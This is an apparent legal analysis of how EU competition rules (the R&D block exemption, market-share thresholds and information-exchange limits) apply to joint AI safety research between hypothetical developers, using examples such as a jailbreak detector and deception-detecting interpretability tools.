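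Coding tools are a less certain candidate for a separate market. They have professional users, special features and often their own prices. When a company offers all its customers the same options and they sort themselves into groups by what they choose, the Commission may define separate markets, as it may for business and economy airline tickets. But programmers can also ask a general assistant for code or connect a model to their own software. Records of which products coding customers switch to would be better evidence than the labels on price lists. If most switch to general-purpose products, coding tools are not a separate market.

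Safety tooling includes filters, monitoring software and evaluation services. Customers cannot use these products in place of a model, so the products probably do not belong to the market for model access. They may not form a single market either, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests cannot replace an independent evaluator such as E. Developers also build much of this tooling for themselves or include it in the price of model access, which leaves fewer separate sales from which to calculate market shares.

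### How to calculate shares for joint research

According to the recitals of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), the 25% market-share limit in the R&D block exemption is meant to exclude agreements that could let competitors eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The limit applies to the parties' market shares at the time they enter into the agreement.

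Only existing products that the research could improve, substitute or replace count towards market share. An improved or substitute product belongs to the same market as the old one, while a replacement meets the same demand but belongs to a different market, as compact discs did when they replaced vinyl records. If C and D develop an automated evaluator to replace teams of human testers, they would have to count their sales of human testing, even though the evaluator works quite differently. They would not count their sales of image generators unless the research could improve those too. If the research has no link to any existing product, no market share limit applies.

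Parties must calculate market shares from the value of sales if those data are available. Otherwise they may use the volume of sales or, if that is also unavailable, other reliable information such as research spending or capabilities. For AI developers, capabilities might include computing power and specialised staff. These are poor measures of how many customers a developer has, but they may be the only ones for products with no recorded sales.

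This order works poorly for free assistants. A company with many free users and few subscribers has a small share by value and a large one by use. Because it has sales figures, a literal reading would measure its share by value, but those figures reveal little about its competitive position. Developers whose eligibility depends on the choice of measure should not rely on the one that favours them.

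Market shares are normally calculated from the previous calendar year. If that year does not represent the parties' position, they must average their shares over the previous three years. The European Commission gives large irregular orders and shocks to supply or demand as examples. Suppose C and D's combined share rose from 16% to 23% and then to 27%. The average is 22%, which is below the limit. But if they won more customers each year, 27% describes their position accurately, so they cannot use the average. They would have a better case for using it if one unusual government contract explained the last increase.

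Under an extra rule for paid research, a company that pays several competitors to work on the same product must add all their market shares to its own. This is because the company might shut other rivals out, particularly if it alone may exploit the results. If C pays D to develop a monitoring tool, their combined share is 14%. If C also pays a competitor with 13% of the market to work on the same tool, the total is 27%, which is above the limit.

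### One agreement, four results

C and D now plan joint research to stop AI models from writing code with security flaws. Suppose customers spent €10 billion on model access last year, including €2 billion for coding. C's sales were €1 billion, including €480 million for coding. D's were €400 million, including €60 million for coding.

If model access is one market, their combined share by value is (1,000 + 400) ÷ 10,000, or 14%. If access for coding is a separate market, their combined share is (480 + 60) ÷ 2,000, or 27%.

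Market shares are different when measured by volume, here assumed to be counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. Of 1,000 trillion tokens sold, C supplied 80 trillion and D 200 trillion, a combined share of 28%. Of the 200 trillion sold for coding, C supplied 34 trillion and D 12 trillion, a combined share of 23%.

| Developer | All model access, by value | All model access, by volume | Coding only, by value | Coding only, by volume |
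|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 27% | 30% | 32% |
| B | 25% | 18% | 28% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 8% | 24% | 17% |
| D | 4% | 20% | 3% | 6% |
| Others | 26% | 27% | 15% | 18% |
| **C and D together** | **14%** | **28%** | **27%** | **23%** |
| **Within the 25% limit?** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

D charges very little, so its share of tokens is much larger than its share of revenue. In the narrow market, C has a larger share of revenue than of tokens because its coding customers pay high prices.

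C and D have sales values, so they must use them and cannot switch to tokens to lower their market share from 27% to 23%. Whether the agreement exceeds the limit then depends on whether coding is a separate market. If both market definitions are plausible, the cautious course is to assume that it does and assess the agreement individually.

They may also struggle to work out the market total, because they know only their own sales. Asking A and B for detailed figures could create a new problem under Article 101. Independent market research is safer, even if less exact.

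Shares in a technology market are calculated differently. A company that licenses out a technology adds its own sales of products containing the technology to those of all its licensees, then divides the total by all sales of competing products, whichever technology they use. The European Commission prefers this method to counting licence fees, partly because reliable data on fees are hard to get.

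This method could greatly increase D's share. Suppose that cloud companies among the "others" sold €1.2 billion of access to D's open-weight model last year. If those companies count as D's licensees, D's technology share is (400 + 1,200) ÷ 10,000, or 16%, although its own sales account for only 4%. Adding C's 10% gives 26%, which would exceed the limit in the technology market even if all model access were a single product market. Companies that only run D's model internally sell no access to it, so their use would not add to D's share.

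### Why public revenue and user figures are not enough

AI companies often announce their annualised revenue, which is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this can be far above its sales in the previous calendar year. If C's monthly sales rose steadily from €50 million in January to €120 million in December, its annualised revenue in December would be €1.44 billion, but its sales for that year would be about €1.02 billion.

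Such figures usually cover the whole world and several products, so they cannot show how much a company sold to European programmers. Companies can also account differently for sales through cloud partners, recording either everything the customer pays or only what they receive from the partner.

User numbers have similar problems. Weekly and monthly users are different measures, and a person who uses two assistants counts once for each company. A company's total may also include people who came across its assistant inside another product and never chose it. These figures can help show which companies matter and whether their positions are changing, but they are not enough on their own to establish that two developers are just above or below a legal threshold.

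### The share thresholds and the 10% rule

| Threshold | Agreements it applies to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% combined | Agreements between competitors | The Commission treats any restriction by effect as too slight to matter |
| 15% for each party | Agreements between companies that do not compete | The same |
| 20% combined | Sustainability standards | Provides one way to meet the last of the six conditions of the soft safe harbour |
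| 25% combined | Research agreements between competitors | Makes the block exemption available if the agreement meets its other conditions |

Above any of these thresholds, the parties have to assess their agreement individually.

The 10% and 15% limits come from the Commission's 2014 notice on agreements of minor importance, known as the De Minimis Notice. If it is unclear whether the parties compete, the 10% limit applies. C and E would not count as competitors, since E sells no models, and C's 10% share is within the 15% limit for non-competitors. An agreement between A and E would not qualify, because A has 35%.

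The parties must stay within the limit in every market that the agreement affects. Suppose D works with another small developer that has 5% of all model access. Their combined share is 9%, so they qualify if that is the only market. But if there is a separate coding market where the other developer has 10% and D has 3%, their combined share there is 13%, and an agreement that affects coding loses the protection.

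Both limits fall to 5% when similar agreements by different suppliers or distributors together shut competitors out of a market. The Commission considers this unlikely if such agreements cover less than 30% of the market. The 5% limit could become relevant if many model developers signed exclusive contracts with the cloud companies that distribute their products.

The parties keep the protection if their share exceeds the limit by no more than two percentage points during two successive calendar years. D and its partner could therefore grow from 9% to 11% without having to reassess their agreement immediately.

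The notice never protects restrictions by object. In its 2012 *Expedia* judgment, the Court of Justice held that an agreement that may affect trade between Member States and has an anti-competitive object restricts competition appreciably by its nature. The Commission also excludes agreements containing restrictions that its block exemptions list as "hardcore", such as price fixing. Two developers with market shares of 1% each therefore cannot rely on the notice if they fix prices or agree to delay their models.

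When the rule applies, the Commission will not open proceedings. It will also not fine companies that assumed in good faith they were within the limits. National authorities and courts may take the notice into account but do not have to follow it. D should therefore keep its sales data and a record of how it defined the market, in case a customer later claims damages.

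## The conditions of the research and development block exemption

C and D's combined market share of 14% is above the 10% limit for minor agreements but well below the 25% limit in Regulation 2023/1066, the R&D block exemption. If their joint research meets the Regulation's other conditions, it needs no individual assessment.

Suppose C and D work with E, the evaluation institute, to build a detector that flags jailbreaks in user inputs. C contributes engineers and records of attacks on its own model, D contributes its open-weight model for experiments, and E designs the tests.

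The three have little precedent to rely on. *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (VBB, 2023), a law firm's client note, reports that there is practically no case law on research agreements and that European authorities have investigated very few. VBB sees more risk in disputes between the partners. If D stopped paying its share and C sued, D could argue that the clause it had broken was unenforceable under competition law.

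### Joint and paid-for research

The Regulation defines research and development broadly, including theoretical analysis, experiments and the technical testing of products. But the agreement must concern a contract product or contract technology, meaning one that results from the research. The detector easily meets this condition. It is less clear whether the 2025 cross-evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic does, because the companies produced findings about existing models and no new product or technology. Agreements outside the definition need individual assessment, although tests like these usually fall outside Article 101(1).

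Research is "joint" if the parties use a joint team, hire a third party together or divide the work between them. It is "paid-for" if one party finances the work and does none of it. C, D and E all do part of the work, so their research is joint. If E were a party to the agreement and did all the work while C and D only paid, the research would be paid-for, and a stricter way of adding up market shares would apply.

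The exemption also covers a later agreement between the same parties to exploit the results together, but only if the original research agreement met the conditions. C and D should therefore draft the research contract carefully even if they have no plans yet to sell the detector.

### Access to results and existing know-how

Article 3 requires the contract to give every party full access to the final results, including any resulting intellectual property and know-how, for both further research and exploitation. Access must begin as soon as the results are available, which may be before the project ends. The parties can charge each other for access, for example because one contributed more than another, but the price must not be so high that it effectively impedes access. A fee that one party could easily pay might be too high for another.

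Research institutes can agree to use the results only for further research. The European Commission gives the example of a pesticide producer that pays a university to improve an ingredient. Only the producer may exploit the results, and the university may use them only in its research. The agreement still qualifies for the exemption.

C and D could put the same limit on E. But applying a technology counts as exploitation under the Regulation, so the limit might stop E from using the detector to evaluate other developers' models. If C and D want those evaluations to improve, they should let E use the detector for that purpose.

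Article 4 applies only if the parties do not exploit the results jointly. Each party must then have access to the know-how that the others had before the project, where it is indispensable for exploiting the results. If the detector works only on messages that C's own software has first decoded, D can't use the detector without that software, so C must share it, though it can charge a reasonable licence fee. C doesn't have to share its old attack records, even if they helped to train the detector, as long as the finished product runs without them.

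### Joint exploitation

Exploitation covers making or distributing a contract product, applying a contract technology, and licensing the rights or passing on the know-how needed for either. Parties exploit results jointly if they use a joint team, hire a third party together, or specialise by dividing up tasks, customers, territories or fields of use.

Article 5 limits joint exploitation to results that are indispensable for making the product or applying the technology. The results must also have intellectual property protection or count as know-how. The European Commission defines know-how as practical information that is secret, substantial and described well enough for someone to verify that it is both. If C, D and E publish their method in full, it stops being know-how because it is no longer secret. They could still rely on copyright in the detector's code.

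If C runs the detector as a service and both C and D sell it to customers, Article 5 requires their contract to oblige C to fill D's orders. This requirement does not apply if they distribute the detector jointly or agree that only C will sell it.

The Regulation does not cover licences that the parties grant to outsiders. Those fall under separate technology transfer rules, and the Guidelines refer to the 2014 version of those rules. The Commission has since adopted a revised version, which was due to take effect on 1 May 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU overhauls tech licensing rules, reshaping competition limits*.

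### How long the exemption lasts

Under Article 6, the research remains exempt even if C grows quickly after the parties sign and raises the combined share to 30%. The agreement must, however, meet the other conditions for as long as it lasts.

If the parties exploit the results separately, the exemption ends when the research ends. If they exploit them jointly, it continues for seven years after they first put the detector on the EU market, whatever their share becomes. After that, it continues only while their combined share of the detector's own market is no more than 25%.

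If the parties' market share is within the limit when the seven years end but later rises above it, the exemption lasts for two more calendar years after the year of the rise. Under the previous regulation, according to an article on Mondaq, the parties had two years only if their share stayed below 30%, and one year if it went higher.

Suppose C and D start selling the detector in the EU on 1 March 2028. The seven years end on 1 March 2035. The Regulation expires on 30 June 2035, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) notes. C and D would therefore have about four months of protection under the 25% test, and would then depend on whatever replaced the Regulation. When the current rules came in, parties to existing agreements that met the old rules had two years to adapt them.

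The detector is unlikely to stay useful for seven years without major changes. An updated version probably wouldn't start a new seven-year period, because separate periods apply only to products in separate markets.

### Hardcore and excluded restrictions

Article 8 lists the hardcore restrictions. A single one removes the exemption from the whole agreement, however small the parties are. An agreement must not:

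- limit a party's freedom to do other research, alone or with outsiders, in an unconnected field at any time, or in the same or a connected field after the joint research ends;
- limit output or sales;
- fix the prices or licence fees that third parties pay;
- limit the territories or customers for passive sales, which are sales in response to unsolicited requests;
- limit active sales, in which the seller seeks out the customer, unless the agreement has allocated those customers or territories exclusively to one party;
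- make a party turn away customers who would resell the product elsewhere in the EU;
- make it difficult for users or resellers to buy the product from other resellers in the EU.

There are exceptions for joint exploitation. If C and D sell the detector through a joint company, they can set its sales targets and the price its immediate customers pay. They can also agree not to sell competing detectors while they exploit this one together. If they sell the detector separately, they cannot agree on the price.

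Article 9 lists the excluded restrictions, which have milder consequences than hardcore restrictions. One is a promise not to challenge the validity of relevant intellectual property rights after the research or the agreement has ended. This promise is excluded because the parties know the technology well and may be the first to notice that a patent office granted a patent in error. The contract may still let one party end the agreement if the other challenges a patent.

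The other excluded restriction is a promise not to license the results to third parties. This promise is acceptable if at least one party exploits the results by supplying third parties in the EU. C would probably meet that condition by selling model access with the detector built in, but it would not do so if it used the detector only for internal tests.

The block exemption does not cover an excluded restriction, but it still covers the rest of the agreement if the two are separable. The excluded restriction is not presumed unlawful and needs individual assessment.

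The detector contract might contain these clauses:

| Clause | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Each party receives the finished detector, its code and its documentation once it passes the final tests." | Passes | Gives the access that Article 3 requires |
| "E will use the results only for research." | Passes | E is a research institute |
| "D may run the detector but may not study or modify it." | Exemption lost | Denies D access for further research |
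| "C will license the decoding software to D at a reasonable fee." | Passes | Gives the access that Article 4 requires |
| "During the project, no party will work on another jailbreak detector." | Passes | Article 8 protects research in the same field only after the project |
| "For two years after the project, no party will work on another jailbreak detector." | Exemption lost | Hardcore limit on later research |
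| "C and D will each sell the detector for at least €1,000 a month." | Exemption lost | Hardcore price fixing |
| "C and D will release no new model until the detector stops 95% of test attacks." | Exemption very probably lost | Limits sales, and there is no exception for safety |
| "D will never challenge C's patents on the detector." | Clause loses protection | Excluded restriction; the rest survives if separable |

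Even if an agreement passes these tests, the Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption if the agreement turns out to harm competition, for instance because too few rival research projects remain.

### Where safety work fits badly

The access rules rest on the assumption that partners gain from sharing what they produce, but safety researchers sometimes have good reason not to share. Suppose the project produces a set of prompts that defeat the safeguards of every leading model. C wants to withhold the prompts from D because D's users run D's model on their own computers, where D cannot install a fix.

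Article 3 does not let C do this. D is entitled to any know-how resulting from the research, and the European Commission says that parties cannot restrict access for further research. The special rule for research institutes wouldn't allow C to keep the prompts from E either, because it limits how an institute uses the results and does not permit the other parties to withhold them.

C could argue that the prompts are only an interim product and that the detector is the final result. This is plausible if the contract defines them this way from the start and the detector works without the prompts. It is much less plausible if researchers need the prompts to improve the detector, because D would then have a formal right of access for further research but could not improve the detector.

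A better solution is to give every party access on the same secure terms. Named employees could study the prompts on a monitored computer, without making copies. The Regulation requires "full access" but does not specify that each party must have its own copy. There is so little case law that the parties cannot be sure an authority or court would accept this arrangement.

Model weights, the trained parameters, raise a similar problem. Suppose C builds the detector on top of its secret model, so that D can't run the detector without the model. If the weights count as know-how, Article 4 entitles D to access them. They are secret and useful, but it is debatable whether billions of learned numbers are "practical information, resulting from experience and testing". Even if they are not know-how, D can claim access under Article 3 if they become part of the finished detector.

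C might offer access through an API and keep the weights on its own servers. This could be enough for a partner that also sells access over the internet, but it would be much less useful to D, whose customers download its model and need a detector they can download too. The parties can avoid the problem by building the detector on D's open-weight model, since its weights are not secret.

Article 8(a) conflicts most directly with the aims of safety research. If the team finds a way to generate jailbreaks automatically, and C, D and E agree that none of them will develop it further after the project, their promise is a hardcore restriction, whatever its motive. The European Commission based the Regulation partly on the expectation that consumers benefit from an "increased volume and effectiveness" of research, whereas these parties want less research of one kind. The promise is also unlikely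 to pass individual assessment, because the Commission considers that hardcore restrictions will rarely be indispensable.

The parties can still bar each other from separate work in the same or a connected field while the project lasts. They probably couldn't prolong the ban by formally keeping a finished project open. They can also agree to keep the dangerous method secret from outsiders, as long as each of them remains free to use it in research. Any party can also decide to stop, provided that it has not coordinated the decision with the others.

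An attacker could study the detector to learn how to evade it, so C and D might draw up a joint list of customers neither will supply. On a literal reading of Article 8, such a list is a hardcore restriction because it limits the customers to whom the parties may make passive sales.

A limit on use is safer because, according to the recitals, field-of-use restrictions do not count as customer restrictions. C and D could therefore agree to license the detector only for protecting AI systems, and each could then vet its own buyers independently. The Regulation treats such mutual limits as joint exploitation, so the contract must also comply with Article 5.

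### A and B above the limit

If A and B build the same detector with E, their 60% share rules out the exemption, however well they draft the contract. The same would apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic if they developed a safety product together and together held more than 25% of a market whose products it could improve. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) does not describe their current partnerships in enough detail to show whether they include joint development.

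A and B must then assess their agreement individually, but the European Commission states in the Regulation that agreements above the limit are not presumed to restrict competition or to fail the conditions of Article 101(3).

Example 3 in Chapter 2 of the Guidelines shows how such an assessment works. Two engineering companies with 15% and 20% of the EU market for a vehicle component combine their efforts to improve it so that cars use less fuel. Each will keep making and selling the component independently. Three other significant manufacturers compete with them. The component has a life cycle of three to five years, and in each of the last three years a major manufacturer has introduced a new version or upgrade.

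The venture reduces the number of separate research efforts, but the European Commission thinks it is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. Even if it did, it would probably meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). Faster development of a fuel-saving component is a benefit, the companies plausibly claim that they need to combine their research to achieve it, and competition from rivals would push them to pass the benefit on.

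Like these companies, A and B would still sell their models separately, and AI developers replace their models faster than manufacturers replaced the component. A and B could also argue that the detector is a minor part of their service. The Commission considers the market for a final product only if the component is technically or economically key to it and at least one party has market power there. A's 35% share may give it market power. Whether the detector is key depends on the customers. A hobbyist may not care about it, while a bank might refuse to buy a model without one.

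The main difference is the strength of the remaining competitors, which in Example 3 have 65% of the market and include three significant manufacturers. A and B's competitors have 40%, of which C has 10% and D has 4%. The Commission considers harm in existing markets likely only if the parties together have a strong position, entry is difficult and competitors cannot constrain them, for example because they have fewer resources or less skill. A and B have a strong position, so they would need evidence on the other two points. The best evidence would be a good rival detector, such as the one C, D and E are building.

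If the project does restrict competition, A and B must prove that it meets the four conditions. The money that B saves by closing its own detector team would not be enough. They would have to show that the joint detector will arrive sooner, or is more likely to work, and that this outweighs the loss of a separate research effort. Their case is stronger if they contribute different skills, for example if A has more data on attacks and B has better detection methods. But the Commission thinks customers are less likely to receive enough of the benefit the more market power A and B have.

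A and B have one advantage over C and D: because they cannot use the exemption, they do not have to meet its access conditions. They could let only E hold the dangerous prompts and explain why safety required it. They would still need to avoid the hardcore restrictions, which are at least as hard to justify for two companies with 60% of the market.

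## Innovation competition and the number of rival research efforts

A and B exceed the 25% limit for their detector project because the detector would improve products that both companies already sell. Some safety research has no such link to an existing product, so there are no market shares to add up. The two largest developers can then use the block exemption even if they are each other's closest rivals in that research. In 2022 the Commission proposed to deal with this by counting rival research efforts. It later dropped the proposal, but the number of rivals can still decide whether an agreement is lawful.

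### Competing without a product to sell

When developers compete with existing products and one of them leaves the market, prices and choice soon change. A loss of innovation competition, meaning rivalry in research, is harder to see. Suppose developers A and B are each looking for a way to detect deception inside a model, and B gives up. No customer immediately pays more or loses a product, but customers may get a worse tool years later, or none, and they won't know what B would have built.

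US authorities define an innovation market as research directed to particular new or improved goods or processes, together with the close substitutes for that research (quoted in *Innovation Markets*). Ibáñez Colomo observes in *Restrictions on innovation* (2015) that firms in high-technology industries compete less on price and output and more on developing new products. The EU courts accept that innovation can be the main form of competition in some markets, according to *The Role of Innovation in Enforcement Cases* (2023), a European Union note to the OECD. The courts also do not require an authority to show that harm to innovation has already happened.

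The block exemption defines competitors more narrowly. Under the Regulation, "competing undertakings" are firms that supply a product or technology that the joint research could improve, substitute or replace, or that would probably start supplying one within three years. Two firms trying to develop the first vaccine against a virus do not meet this definition, because there is no existing vaccine to replace. The European Commission acknowledges that such firms may still compete in innovation.

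Article 6(2) exempts agreements between firms that are not competing undertakings for as long as the research lasts, whatever their market shares. It applies in three main situations:

- only one party is an actual or potential competitor on the existing market;
- the research would create an entirely new demand, as the vaccine would;
- the research is at an early stage and not yet closely related to a specific product or technology.

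A could use the first of these to build a jailbreak detector with E alone, despite A's 35% share, as long as E sells nothing that the detector could improve or replace. The third matters most for joint work by A and B. It may cover a study of how models represent goals. It would not cover a study meant to make their next models more reliable, because both companies already sell models that the study could improve.

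Many projects fall between these two. The test is how closely the research relates to a product when the parties sign. An authority could argue that A and B are always competing undertakings, because nearly all AI safety research is meant to improve AI models in the end. But any early research might eventually improve some product, so if that possibility were enough, the third situation would hardly ever arise.

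Much of this early work is also basic research, which generally does not restrict competition. The parties can fall back on the exemption if an authority decides that the work is more applied than they thought.

### The three-efforts test

In 2022 the Commission was concerned that the block exemption might not protect innovation competition when no market share could be calculated. Its draft Regulation, published that March, added a condition that firms competing in innovation could use the exemption only if at least three other research efforts, independent of the parties and comparable with theirs, remained. Counting the joint effort, this meant at least four in all after an agreement. The condition applied to research on new products and technologies and to what Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The New Draft EU Horizontal Antitrust Rules* (2022) describes as "R&D poles", meaning research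 directed mainly towards a specific aim.

The European Commission discussed the test with 33 people from law firms, companies and associations at a workshop on 13 September 2022. Participants from all three groups called it unworkable, according to the Commission's *Review of the R&D Block Exemption Regulation*. Research is usually highly confidential, so companies do not know enough about their rivals' work to count competing projects or judge whether they are comparable. Drug companies can learn something from patent applications, but many industries have no equivalent source.

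The Commission also asked about a narrower version, which would apply only if the parties were already running comparable projects when they signed. Most participants thought this would be just as complex and uncertain. Several, mainly companies and law firms, said there was little problem to solve. They argued that research is too unpredictable for an early agreement to restrict competition appreciably, and that its benefits generally outweigh any harm.

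Companies and their lawyers had an interest in a looser rule, so their view that early agreements are generally harmless deserves some caution. Their point about information is stronger, because a block exemption is supposed to let firms check for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and they cannot do that if the answer depends on their rivals' secrets.

Participants suggested that the Commission should instead withdraw the exemption from individual agreements that cause concern, and the Commission adopted this approach. The European Commission's *Explanatory Note on the Main Changes Proposed* (2023) gives no reason for dropping the test, but Bristows' *The New EU R&D Block Exemption and Guidelines* (2023) cites the heavy criticism and says the test would have made the law much less certain. The UK Government's *The Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption)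 Order 2022* (2022) includes a version of the test, so a project that also affects the UK may still need three rivals.

### Withdrawing the exemption

The Commission may withdraw the exemption under Article 10 of the Regulation, and national authorities may do so under Article 11. Article 10(2)(e) allows the Commission to withdraw it if an agreement would substantially restrict innovation competition in a particular field, for example where the research would create an entirely new demand and few comparable independent projects exist when the parties sign. The provision does not set a minimum number of such projects.

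To withdraw the exemption, the authority must prove that the agreement restricts competition under Article 101(1) and fails at least one of the four conditions of Article 101(3). A small number of rivals is not enough by itself. This burden of proof helps the parties, because without the exemption they would have to prove that they met all four conditions.

Withdrawal of the exemption applies only to future cooperation. If the Commission withdrew it from a project between A and B in 2029, their earlier cooperation would remain exempt, and they would not owe fines or damages for it under Article 101. When it withdraws the exemption, the Commission can also find that the agreement infringes Article 101, order the companies to end it, and require changes to their conduct or structure. A national authority must consult the Commission before withdrawing an exemption.

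The power has rarely been used. The European Commission cites only two decisions, both from the early 1990s, one about ice cream and the other about Peugeot cars.

Relying on withdrawal of the exemption instead of a count of rivals reduced the burden on harmless agreements but made it more likely that harmful ones would go ahead. Under the 2022 draft, developers that could not identify three rivals would have had to assess even a harmless agreement individually. Now they can start work, and an authority has to find the harmful agreements and build a case against them. By then, B may have closed its laboratory and lost its researchers, and ending the joint project would not bring B's own project back. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, it likewise reasoned that a final decision could not undo the abandonment of products under development.

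The Guidelines contain a special rule for such irreversible steps. If enough outsiders have competing projects when the parties agree to abandon their own and pool their work, that decision remains lawful even if the outsiders later fail. A and B should therefore record which rival projects exist when they sign. An authority can still reassess other parts of the contract as the market changes, such as an agreement to sell the results together.

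Article 10(2) also allows withdrawal of the block exemption if the parties, without an "objectively valid reason", do not exploit their results with third parties, for example by refusing to license them. Developers who withhold a method for generating jailbreaks could argue that its danger is such a reason, but they would find it harder to justify withholding a harmless method for detecting jailbreaks.

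### Two prototypes become one

Example 1 in Chapter 2 of the Guidelines shows how an agreement can qualify for the exemption and still be likely to lose it. Two companies, X and Y, have each invested heavily in a new miniaturised electronic component that will create an entirely new demand. Each expects to bring its prototype to market in about 18 months, and nobody else is developing a substitute.

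Both companies expect whichever component goes on sale first to be a great success and the second to lose money. Both expect a considerable profit if they launch together. They therefore set up a joint venture that will develop X's prototype, make the component and supply it to both of them. Y will abandon its own prototype. X and Y will sell the component separately, and they expect it to be ready in less than a year.

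The companies are not competing undertakings, so Article 6(2) exempts their agreement if it meets the other conditions. But the European Commission thinks the agreement would probably restrict innovation competition, because the only two projects would become one shortly before launch and the companies would avoid a race to be first. Selling the component separately does not change this, because the harm happens before the component is ready to sell.

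The Commission accepts that an earlier launch is a benefit under Article 101(3), but doubts that saving several months would make up for losing Y's version, which would probably have reached customers before X's or soon after it. Customers would therefore not receive a fair share of the benefit. The Commission would probably withdraw the exemption and prohibit the agreement.

Suppose A and B each have a prototype that reads a model's internal activity to tell whether the model is lying. If no existing product does this, A and B are in much the same position as X and Y. If the tool would replace monitoring software that both sell, the 25% limit applies instead and is measured by their sales of that software.

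A and B might argue that a race would lead both to launch an unreliable tool. The Commission did not consider this argument in Example 1, where the only risk of racing was financial. A and B could present better testing as a benefit under Article 101(3), but they would need to explain why they could not each test properly before launch. Agreeing to hold the tool back would raise a separate problem, because it would be an agreement to limit development.

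Their position would be easier if the projects were at an earlier stage. The Commission considers harm more likely when projects are close to launch, because the outcome of early research is much less certain. Their position would be easier still if C, D and E each had a serious project of their own.

### Counting rivals in frontier AI

The Commission says that harm is generally unlikely if a "sufficient number" of outsiders have competing projects, but it gives no figure for research agreements. Its 2014 guidelines on technology licensing offer a rough comparison. The European Union told the OECD that, under those guidelines, an infringement is unlikely if the agreement contains no hardcore restrictions and at least four other independently controlled technologies could replace the licensed one.

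The number of rival research efforts depends on which efforts are comparable. The UK Government gives the most detailed criteria, which do not bind the Commission but are sensible for assessing any rival project. They cover the size, stage and timing of the research, the rival's money, staff, know-how and previous work, and whether the rival is able and likely to exploit the results. For early research, the Commission also considers the aims of each line of research and the specialisation of each team. It may use research spending, patents or patent citations as measures. Patents are a poor measure of AI safety research because much of it appears in papers or stays secret, so staff, computing power and published results would be better measures.

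Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic merged their interpretability research and their research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A rough count of the research efforts remaining in December 2026 might look like this.

| Which efforts count as comparable | Frontier models | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with similar resources and results | Google | Google DeepMind |
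| Also those that could plausibly catch up, or that specialise in the field | SpaceXAI, Meta and Amazon | Goodfire, a specialised start-up |
| Also open-weight developers and institutes | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | EleutherAI, a non-profit, and university groups |
| **Total** | **1, 4 or 7** | **1, 2 or more than 3** |

For frontier models, the middle count seems the most reasonable minimum, because a developer some months behind can still put pressure on the leaders if the joint project will take years. There is a good case for including the Chinese developers too, since customers in the EU can download their open-weight models. But this count would not bring OpenAI and Anthropic within the exemption. They already sell the products their research would improve, so they would need to meet the 25% limit. The number of rivals would help them only in an individual assessment.

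Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, which might weaken their incentive to compete with a project that Anthropic had joined. Their research efforts would still count as rivals under the UK definition, which excludes only efforts that a party to the agreement takes part in or finances.

In interpretability, the number of rival research efforts depends mostly on whether research institutes count. They have less computing power than AI developers and usually cannot look inside the leading closed models. If the joint project aims to explain how those models work, an institute that studies small open-weight models is not doing comparable research. If the project aims to find general principles, the institute may be a serious rival. Open-weight developers matter even if they do no interpretability research themselves, because others can study their models.

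An institute such as E also has no commercial model to use its discoveries in. This does not necessarily exclude it under the UK criteria, because a rival may exploit results indirectly, for example by licensing a method to developers. The UK test also counts outsiders that could start a comparable effort on their own, so a large developer without an interpretability team might qualify.

The workshop's complaint about secrecy applies more to training frontier models than to interpretability research. Interpretability teams publish many of their methods, so the parties could probably identify their main rivals. Developers reveal much less about how they train new frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not safely learn more by asking Google about its plans.

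### Fewer approaches or more research

Joint research can reduce the variety of methods being tried even when many rival teams remain. Suppose company A tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, while company B trains simple classifiers to recognise signs of deception in the model's internal activity. Nobody yet knows which approach will work on more capable models. If the two companies merge their teams and choose A's method, five other teams using that method would not replace B's work. The companies would also lose an independent check on each other's results, and a mistake in the shared method could affect both companies' models.

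This can happen even if the contract leaves A and B free to do other research. The European Commission says that coordination alone can restrict competition, for example by leading one party to abandon its project. B's managers may see little reason to pay for a second team once the joint one exists.

The best argument for pooling research is that some of it might not otherwise happen. A method for detecting deception would benefit every developer and the public, but the company that paid for it might earn little, especially if it published the method for safety reasons. Each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work. Sharing the cost may make the project worthwhile for all of them.

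This argument affects both the first and second steps of the assessment. If neither A nor B would have started the project alone, their agreement removes no rival effort. They may be able to show this even though each could afford the work and so could not claim to be objectively unable to do it alone.

They would need evidence, such as budgets showing that each had rejected the project before the talks began. The EU courts do not accept "vague, general and theoretical" claims about innovation, and they rejected Microsoft's argument that sharing technical information with competitors would reduce its own incentive to innovate. A's general statement that safety research is underfunded would not be enough, particularly if A already had a team working on the same question.

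A and B can share the cost of a large experiment and still pursue both approaches if the joint project adds to their own programmes instead of replacing them. Hiring for the joint project could put their exemption at risk. Under Article 10(2)(a), the Commission may withdraw the exemption if an agreement substantially limits other firms' ability to do related research, for example because research capacity is scarce. If the joint project employed most of the few people who could do the work, C, D and E might be unable to staff rival projects even if they could fund them.

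## Which safety information is commercially sensitive

Developers can discuss a good deal of safety work with rivals, but they cannot safely ask about rivals' plans for new models. What they can discuss depends mainly on whether the information is commercially sensitive. This matters to small developers too. The law firm HSF Kramer points out that the Guidelines contain no market-share safe harbour for information exchange, because some exchanges can be unlawful even between firms with very small shares.

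### The definition

The European Commission treats information as commercially sensitive if a firm in a competitive market would need to protect it to maintain or improve its position. Article 101(1) applies if exchanging the information is likely to influence competitors' strategy, for example by reducing their uncertainty about the market. Prices are the standard example of such information, and others are costs, capacity, production, market shares, customers and plans to enter or leave a market. Inaccurate information can also be commercially sensitive. If one developer exaggerates the abilities of its next model, another may still change its plans.

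The Court of Justice interpreted strategic information broadly in its 2024 judgment in *Banco BPN*. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks a total of €225 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024). The OECD staff background paper *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that the authority objected to the exchange itself and did not allege a separate price-fixing agreement. The Court held that strategic information includes any data that firms do not already know and that is likely to reduce their uncertainty about each other's future conduct on any parameter of competition. According to LexBlog, information is confidential unless all the firms active in the market already know it, so a test result that A has shown only to B is still confidential.

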